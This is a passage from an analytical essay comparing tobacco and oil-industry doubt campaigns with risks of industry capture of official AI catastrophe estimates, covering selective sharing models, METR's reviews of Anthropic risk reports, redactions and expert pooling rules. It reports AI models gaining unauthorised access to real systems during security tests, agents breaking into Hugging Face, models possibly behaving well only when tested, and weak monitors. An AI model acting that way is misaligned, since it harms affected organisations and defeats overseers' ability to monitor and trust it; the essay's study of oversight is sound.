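Suppose researchers compare pairs of similar people, one exposed to a substance and one not, and record which of the two has worse health. If the exposure had no effect, the exposed person would do worse in 50% of pairs, but it is harmful and the figure is 55%. By chance, a study of 10 pairs will still show no excess harm about 50% of the time, compared with about 18% for a study of 100 pairs. If scientists have funding to study 1,000 pairs in total, they can run 100 small studies, of which about 50 will show no excess harm, or 10 large ones, of which about 2 will. A lobbyist who wants reassuring studies to hand out will therefore find many more genuine ones if the scientists run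 small studies.

These counts include ties, such as five pairs out of ten. Weatherall and colleagues count only results below half, which would leave about 26 small studies or 1 large one.

Their model goes further and calculates what a policymaker would believe. The policymaker considers two possibilities: either the exposed person does worse in 55% of pairs, or in only 45%. She updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this example the rule takes a simple form:

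$$\text{new odds of harm} = \text{old odds of harm} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{d}$$

Here *d* is the number of pairs in which the exposed person did worse, minus the number in which they did better. Over all 1,000 pairs, *d* is about 550 − 450 = 100, and someone who began undecided would end up with odds of about 500 million to one that exposure is harmful.

Now suppose she hears directly from only half the scientists, which gives her a *d* of about 50, and a lobbyist sends her every study that came out below half. If the studies are small, the lobbyist's selection has a *d* of about −79, which brings the total to −29, and she concludes the odds are about 350 to 1 *against* harm. If the studies are large, the lobbyist can find only enough to contribute about −8, which brings the total to 42, and she concludes the odds are more than 4,000 to 1 in favour of harm. Both cases have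 the same underlying facts and the same number of pairs.

Part of this effect arises because the policymaker counts some studies twice, once when she hears of them from the scientists and once from the lobbyist. Weatherall and colleagues allow this deliberately, arguing that repetition makes evidence more persuasive, and report that the lobbyist has less influence without it. In the example above, a policymaker who noticed the repeats would end up at about 8 to 1 in favour of harm. She would be right, but far less sure than the evidence warrants. If she heard from only a tenth of the scientists, she would be badly wrong whether or not she noticed the repeats.

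Weatherall and colleagues ran computer simulations of networks of scientists who learn from each other. They found that all the scientists could become more than 99% sure of the truth while policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Adding scientists often made this worse, because a policymaker has time to listen to only some of them and the others produce more stray results for a lobbyist to collect. A long scientific debate also helped the lobbyist wherever the lobbyist was already winning.

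Reporters can have a similar effect without meaning to. In a simulation where a journalist reported one result from each side every round, policymakers eventually reached the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result. American broadcasters worked under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, until 1987, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

Companies can also run their own studies and publish only the favorable ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. A company with enough money to study 1,000 pairs of exposed and unexposed people could run 1,000 studies of one pair each and publish the roughly 450 in which the exposed person did better. But running studies costs more than sharing other people's results, and readers may discount research with a company's name on it.

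The model shows that selective sharing can work, but it cannot establish how much of the delay in regulating tobacco this caused. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge other causes, including the industry's political donations and the fact that many doctors and legislators smoked.

### Recruiting experts

From the 1980s, tobacco companies grew more concerned about passive smoking, because a danger to non-smokers gave governments a reason to ban smoking in offices and restaurants. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes an international programme in which the industry used scientific consultants to shape opinion on the subject. Consultants could attend conferences, write to journals and speak to reporters as scientists, whereas a company spokesman would have aroused suspicion.

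The companies also tried to influence official experts directly. When the US Food and Drug Administration asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products, Philip Morris approached the institute's committee and pointed out that Canadian expert committees had included industry scientists. The committee wanted to hear from everyone with a stake in the matter, so it invited the companies to contribute. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how lawyers helped prepare what the companies told the committee, and finds that the companies were satisfied with the report. Their satisfaction does not prove that they changed it, but the committee's invitation, though reasonable, had let them present themselves as one of two legitimate sides.

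The tobacco industry also attacked experts who opposed it. Landman and Glantz (2009) document how, between 1988 and 1998, the industry worked through third parties to run advertisements and bring lawsuits against Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and to try to have Congress cut off his research funding. Glantz co-wrote that account and several of the best-known studies of the industry's documents, so he is a party to the dispute he describes. The documents are public, so others can check his reading of them.

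Some scientists also complain of pressure from industry's opponents. *Warning* (Phillips, 2007) describes a journal's call for papers on political threats to epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Every submission concerned anti-tobacco activists rather than industry or government. Phillips accuses influential activists of being willing to harm honest researchers whose results they dislike. A few submissions to one journal are weak evidence of a general pattern. But once people know that an industry has manufactured doubt, they can easily dismiss sincere skeptics as paid by industry.

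### Attacking the cancer agency's study

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research institute, coordinated a study of passive smoking in seven European countries. Researchers interviewed 650 people with lung cancer and 1,542 without it, none of whom had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives. *Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer* (1998) reported that people who had lived with a smoking spouse had 1.16 times the odds of lung cancer. Because lung cancer is rare among non-smokers, this means their risk was about 16% higher. People exposed to smoke at work had 1.17 times the odds.

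The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 0.93 to 1.44, so the data were compatible with anything from a 7% lower risk to a 44% higher one. Because the interval included 1, which means no effect, the result was not statistically significant by the usual convention. The best estimate was still a 16% increase, much as earlier studies had led people to expect, so the result was not evidence of safety. A study a little over twice the size with the same estimate would have been statistically significant.

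The same study shows why statistical significance is not a simple test of truth. People exposed to smoke as children had a relative risk of lung cancer of 0.78, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.96. Taken literally, this statistically significant result would mean that growing up with a smoker protects against the disease.

Philip Morris had been preparing for the study for years. In a 1993 memo quoted by The Independent, the company listed among its aims "Delay the progress and/or release" of the research. It also wanted to influence how the agency worded its conclusions. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz found the plans in the industry's files and reported in The Lancet in 2000 that the study cost about $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year on countering it, and up to $4 million more on research.

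The tobacco companies obtained the results early. In March 1998, seven months before the paper came out, the Telegraph in London reported that the World Health Organization had failed to find a link between passive smoking and cancer. The organisation and its cancer agency called this interpretation "false and misleading", but the story spread. According to The Independent, British American Tobacco sent the article to a newspaper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette advertisements. The article presented a result that was not statistically significant as a finding of no risk, and readers could not yet check it against the paper.

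Philip Morris also tried to change the rules for judging such studies. UCSF (2001), Glantz's university, reported on a series of apparently independent seminars on "good epidemiology practices" between 1994 and 2000. The industry hoped to establish a standard under which scientists would disregard relative risks below 2. There is a legitimate argument for such caution, because a small increase in risk can easily come from bias or other differences between the groups. But the standard would have ruled out practically any finding on passive smoking, however many studies agreed. A 16% increase in a rare disease adds little to one person's risk but still causes many deaths when tens of millions of people are exposed.

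### Suing over the EPA's estimate

The other major fight was over a January 1993 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that passive smoking causes about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. The EPA also classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen.

Tobacco companies and growers sued in June. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds said that the EPA had "cherry-picked" its data (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The following summer, Philip Morris (1994) made the case in newspaper advertisements under the slogan "In Any Controversy, Facts Must Matter". It cited a large American study that had found no overall statistically significant link between passive smoking and lung cancer, and asked why the EPA had left it out. This was selective sharing of a real study that independent scientists had published, though the question was fair.

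In July 1998 William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, ruled largely for the industry. According to ELR's summary of *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), he had three main complaints:

- The law under which the EPA did the work required it to consult an advisory group that included industry, and it had not set one up.
- It had left out nearly half the available studies.
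- It had changed its statistical method to get a significant result.

He also found that the EPA had publicly committed to a conclusion before the research began, and he struck out the first six chapters of the report.

The most interesting of these complaints is about the change of method. Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012), a lawyer's critique, explains that the EPA switched from a 95% to a 90% confidence interval without saying why. A 90% interval is narrower, so it excludes "no effect" more easily. For the European figure of 1.16, it would run from roughly 0.97 to 1.39 instead of from 0.93 to 1.44. Using a 90% interval amounts to testing only whether smoke increases the risk, not whether it reduces it. That choice is defensible for a substance already known to cause cancer in smokers, but it is much harder to defend if the agency makes it late and without explanation,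 because nobody can then rule out that the agency chose the method to get the result it wanted.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised Osteen as "gutsy" and noted that in 1995 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had expressed serious reservations about the EPA's report. So not all of the criticism came from people the industry had paid, and some of it was correct. The industry had a motive to attack the estimate whether or not it was sound, and the EPA made the attack easier.

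The EPA won its appeal in December 2002. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that courts could not review the report because it had no legal force. Congress had allowed the EPA to study indoor air but not to regulate it. The judges did not decide whether the figure of 3,000 was right. For more than four years before that ruling, opponents of smoking bans had been able to say truthfully that a federal court had thrown the figure out.

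The EPA's estimate ultimately survived in court because it bound nobody. If countries wrote an official estimate of AI risk into a risk budget, and national regulators used it to restrict companies, those companies would have a much better case for asking a judge to examine the method. The requirement to consult industry also creates a problem. The EPA lost in 1998 partly because it had left the industry off an advisory group, but the Institute of Medicine let the companies contribute and gave them a chance to steer its report.

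The industry gained time in both fights but changed neither estimate. IARC published its estimate of 1.16, the EPA kept its estimate of 3,000, and in 2002 IARC classified passive smoking as a cause of cancer in humans. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's intent is unusually well documented, but it never controlled either assessment, so this was not capture. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* recounts that a 1998 legal settlement closed the American companies' research council and two related bodies, and that a federal court later found the companies guilty of a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

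### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

Exxon's case differs from tobacco's because the company made numerical forecasts that people can now check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every known projection of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

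Exxon's scientists projected average warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. Academic and government models from about the same period averaged 0.19°C. Ten of Exxon's 16 projections, or 63%, were statistically consistent with the temperatures that followed. Several of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12, or 83%, were consistent.

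Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

According to an internal Exxon memo from that same year, the company's public position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Its executives did so for decades. In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". Two years later Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon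 dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's scientists had estimated in 1982 that the higher level would make the world about 1.3°C warmer than the lower one.

ExxonMobil's scientists put the uncertainty in their projections at about 21% either way, similar to the 16% that independent researchers gave, but none of their projections allowed for zero human-caused warming. They predicted that this warming would be detectable by about 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had been detected. In 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainties limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in warming.

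Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, so they are not neutral observers. But their calculations use published methods and public documents, and the comparison does not depend on their opinions. A better objection is that Exxon did not keep its science secret, since five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers that any official could have read. If the company deceived anyone, it did so through what its executives told investors and the public, most of whom do not read climate journals. Like the tobacco companies, it influenced how people received the science more than the science itself. Governments could act more directly, since they can edit the climate panel's summaries.

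### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers could count the people tobacco killed. They could compare 650 people who had lung cancer with people who did not, and run a bigger study if the first was too small. Exxon's critics had to wait longer for evidence, but temperature records eventually confirmed the predicted warming. AI catastrophe has no past cases to study, which changes the argument over an official estimate of its risk.

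The most important difference between AI and the tobacco and oil cases is that much of the doubt about AI risk is genuine. By the 1960s, a tobacco executive who said that scientists were unsure whether smoking caused cancer was misrepresenting their views. An AI executive who says today that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe is being fairly accurate, even if the company also benefits from the claim. Outsiders could show bad faith only with something like Exxon's memos, such as a private estimate that contradicts the public one, and AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

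Showing policymakers all the evidence, which is the remedy for selective sharing, also works less well for forecasts of AI catastrophe. In the model of Weatherall and colleagues, a policymaker who sees all the studies arrives at the truth, because the studies are samples of something real and their errors cancel out. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are not samples of catastrophes, and if most forecasters share a mistaken assumption, a policymaker who reads all their forecasts will share it too. The model fits better with things that researchers can test repeatedly, such as how often an AI system disobeys an instruction to stop. A company that ran many small tests of this and publicised the reassuring ones could mislead people in the same way as in the example with 1,000 pairs.

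The tobacco industry tried to disqualify relative risks below 2. Someone could similarly propose that governments accept a probability of AI catastrophe only if it rests on observed frequencies. This rule would exclude any estimate for an event that has never happened, but it sounds rigorous, and many statisticians might sincerely support it.

Finally, time would do little to settle the dispute. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% per decade and another puts it at 1%, and a government thinks that either is equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the first group had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second a 99% chance. By Bayes' rule, the government should now give the first group a

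$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.99} \approx 48\%$$

chance of being right, compared with 50% at the start. Tobacco companies had to spend heavily to keep their controversy going for a few decades. A controversy over the probability of AI catastrophe could last as long without anyone paying for it.

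## What AI companies control: test results, researchers and research money

AI companies own most of what an official estimate of AI risk would need, including the most capable models, the records of what those models have done, and the data from the software that monitors them. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No outside panel could have tested Model 2 without the company's help, and probably few outsiders knew it existed. In climate science, by contrast, Exxon's scientists forecast global warming well, but university scientists could do it equally well because oil companies did not control the temperature measurements.

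The records matter because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions when one could have happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models at work and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

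Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, or one in 2.3 million counting only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a much higher rate when it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs, or about one in five.

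These figures are consistent because the institute counted a broader class of event in a riskier setting. A panel would want to know how often a model oversteps when it has the chance, but only Anthropic can check in how many of its transcripts a model had that chance. The institute's result did not originate with Anthropic, but it too came from something outsiders cannot normally use, a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards against hacking.

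### Choosing what to test

The UN Panel works from existing research, so it can use a company's finding only after someone has published it. Before that, the company decides what to test, how much of the results to disclose, what to redact from outsiders' reports, and which employees may discuss the results.

A company can limit the evidence about its models by choosing a weak test. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from an internal survey of 16 staff, that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

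METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model was not capable enough. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. It could make up for the company's poor evidence because the model was publicly available. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that never leaves the company.

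### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, which is harder to test for. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it is wrong. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

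Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

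Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

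A panel with only the public version could therefore badly underestimate the risk, even if everything in that version is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year. If the public evidence suggests that monitors would stop 99% of attempts, the panel would put the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000. If the withheld examples suggest that monitors would stop only 90%, the risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times the panel's estimate.

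METR's main reason for agreeing also holds only while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such models are safe whatever their goals, but their successors may not be.

### What the public could not see

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic also estimates that AI speeds up its own research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

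Anthropic's public wording fairly described its central estimate, but left out the company's own doubt about whether it had crossed its threshold for this kind of risk. The omission mattered because the threshold is meant to serve as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

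METR then made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Between August and October it saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. It did not ask for or receive access to use those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

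METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

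Anthropic's reason is plausible, and publishing a method for speeding up AI research might itself increase the risk. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason. When the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its accident study, outsiders similarly could see that it had done so but not why.

Earlier redactions had done less damage. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had redacted from a pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four companies, could state that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR has since gained much deeper access, so it now sees more information that companies want to keep secret.

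That access grew again in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Akinai (2026, in Japanese) reports that under the new terms the company cannot veto METR's publications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" because it cannot publish everything itself.

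In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside evaluators can replace public evidence. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants largely agree on how to do it. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. This objection would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator.

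Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. METR's reviews have been too critical for it to be called compliant, but they have all agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is the conclusion a company most wants to quote.

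### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the logs mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three had done.

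The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

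The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason for its silence, since describing a leak can make it worse. Any company also has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. Nobody has proved intent, which a charge of capture would require. But whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who cannot tell which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal have a reason to avoid talking to METR at all. The three researchers said they feared that the way their dismissals were handled had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

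### Laws that require disclosure

Some governments now compel companies to disclose some of this evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

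These laws will give an outside panel only limited information. SB 53 defines most critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not qualify. Analysts rely on near misses like this to estimate the probability of rare disasters. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. An international panel may see only the anonymised summaries that the state's emergency services office will publish each year from 2027. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can.

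The European Union has stronger powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In a later report on the Hugging Face incident and similar cases, The Next Web says some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest over models still being tested internally, which outsiders know least about.

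### Companies that publish damaging findings

AI companies can reply that much of the evidence against them comes from their own documents. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for break-ins, published what it found, and notified the organisations affected. In its August report, it raised its own risk rating and admitted that for eleven months the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not been running on some 133 million conversations with contractors. The Next Web considers the gap in filtering the report's most serious disclosure, though most of the press led with the risk rating. OpenAI also revealed the Hugging Face break-in itself.

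This differs from the tobacco companies, which kept their research on passive smoking to themselves. But a company that discloses an incident can still influence what people conclude from it. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

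Voluntary disclosure can also bias a probability estimate. A panel that counted published incidents would rate the most candid company as the most dangerous and a secretive rival as the safest. It could not easily correct for this, because it would not know how many incidents the rival had withheld. Companies can foresee this, so they would have less reason to be candid than they do now if an official estimate affected their business.

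### Money for researchers

A panel also needs experts to interpret the evidence, and technology companies fund much of their field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that technology and tobacco companies both used university funding to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, shape the questions that scientists asked, and find sympathetic academics. They also found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had taken money from large technology companies at some point.

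The finding shows how common the financial ties were, but not whether they affected anyone's conclusions. A professor who once held a corporate fellowship to study computer networks may feel no obligation to the company when assessing extinction risk. The tobacco comparison is strongest for the choice of research topics, because a funder can influence that choice without asking anyone to be dishonest.

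For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten the capture of academia and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed people had noticed or feared by 2024, but they do not establish that industry influence changed any particular policy, which Carpenter and Moss's standard would require.

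Later figures suggest that companies now influence research at least as much through the researchers they employ and the models they own as through the money they give away. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that companies had produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. A university that refused all corporate grants could still need a company's permission to study the internal workings of the most capable systems.

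### Is anyone paying for doubt?

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked whether companies might manufacture doubt about superintelligence, as the tobacco industry had about smoking. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people, and in 2018 many experts doubted that anyone would build it or that it would be dangerous. Baum thought that most of this was honest debate. But he expected that large companies facing regulation would have a motive to promote such doubt, and would probably succeed. The subject is so uncertain that evidence can rarely refute a sceptic, and a company would not need to invent sceptics because many already existed.

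As of December 2026, no public document shows an AI company planning to fund doubt about catastrophe, as the Brown & Williamson memo did for tobacco. Several AI company leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe. The industry's visible political spending goes mostly to lobbying and elections, which can influence laws without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

This is only weak evidence that nobody is paying to spread doubt. A company using the strategy Baum describes would give money or publicity to sceptics who already believed what they said, so there would be no false statements to expose. Any such plan might become public only in court, decades later, as the tobacco industry's did.

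## How membership and the averaging rule move the number

Honest experts who have read the same evidence can give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of several hundred. To publish a single figure, an official body would need a pooling rule, a formula that turns several experts' probabilities into one. The seemingly technical choice of formula can make the published number several times higher or lower. The choice of experts can do the same, and outsiders would find it much harder to challenge.

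### Three ways to combine nine opinions

Suppose nine experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

The most familiar rule is the mean, which adds up the *n* answers and divides by *n*:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Here it gives 8.8%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. With an odd number of experts it is

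$$\text{median} = p_{\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}$$

which is the fifth of the nine answers, or 2%.

The third rule, the geometric mean of odds, uses the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An expert who says 20% is giving odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule multiplies all the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

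$$o = \left( \frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n} \right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

For these nine experts, *o* is about 0.024 and *p* is 2.4%.

All three results exceed a risk budget of 1%. If the budget were 5%, the mean would exceed it and the other two results would be below it. The table shows the effect of changing an answer or replacing panel members.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
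|---|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 8.8% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Highest member says 90% instead of 40% | 14.3% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Lowest member says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 8.8% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Two members who say 0.5% replace the two highest | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The mean gives most of the influence to people with high estimates. One member can raise it by more than five percentage points by saying 90% instead of 40%, while the most sceptical member can hardly lower it, even by answering zero. Any single member who says more than 9% keeps the mean above 1%, whatever the other eight say. On a panel of 40, the size of the UN Panel, one member would have to say more than 40% to do the same.

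The odds rule is most sensitive to answers near zero. If the lowest member said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result would fall by more than half. At one in three million, it would be just under the 1% ceiling. A member who said exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the others said. This is a serious weakness because people are bad at telling tiny probabilities apart. In a public survey that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question was asked one way and one in 15 million when it was asked another way.

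A member at either end of the range can exaggerate without moving the median, but changing the membership can move it. With two new members, it drops from 2% to 0.5%. Replacing only the member who said 40% with one who says 0.5% would lower it to 1%, which is enough to meet the ceiling.

Skewing the estimate through appointments also leaves less evidence than exaggerating does. A member who says 90% has to defend that figure to colleagues. If two new members sincerely believe the risk is 0.5%, they have nothing to hide, and whoever appointed them can point to their qualifications. Only the people who drew up the list would know whether they meant to skew the estimate, so capture would be very hard to prove.

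### Statisticians do not agree on a rule

According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, no method of combining experts' judgements is universally accepted, though simple averaging is the most common. There are respectable arguments for each rule. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is correct, because it is half of 1% plus half of 10%.

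Supporters of the odds rule reply that it has done better than the mean on large sets of past forecasting questions. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds triple too, which is not generally true with the mean. But catastrophe questions draw more extreme answers than most questions in those sets, so the odds rule may not do as well on them.

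A government that disliked an official estimate could therefore demand a different rule and cite serious statisticians in support. This would be harder if the panel had committed to a rule before anyone saw the answers.

The panel must also decide whether to pool the experts' overall probabilities or their estimates for each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and three experts estimate the probability of the first, and of the second given the first. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the third says 90% for both. Their overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 90%, and multiplying those medians gives 81%. The panel could honestly publish either number. The UN Panel would face this choice if it asked its members for separate probabilities of the three conditions for loss of control that it named in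 September.

### Why the median rewards honest answers

The economist Hervé Moulin gave the main theoretical argument for the median in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). He looked for voting rules under which nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want.

Of the nine experts, the member who believes the risk is 40% wants the official figure to be as close to 40% as possible. Under the median, she cannot raise it by saying 90%, because her answer is already above the middle. She could change it only by answering below 2%, which would move it further from 40%. Similarly, the member who believes the risk is 0.1% can only raise the figure, away from 0.1%. The member in the middle already has the result he wants.

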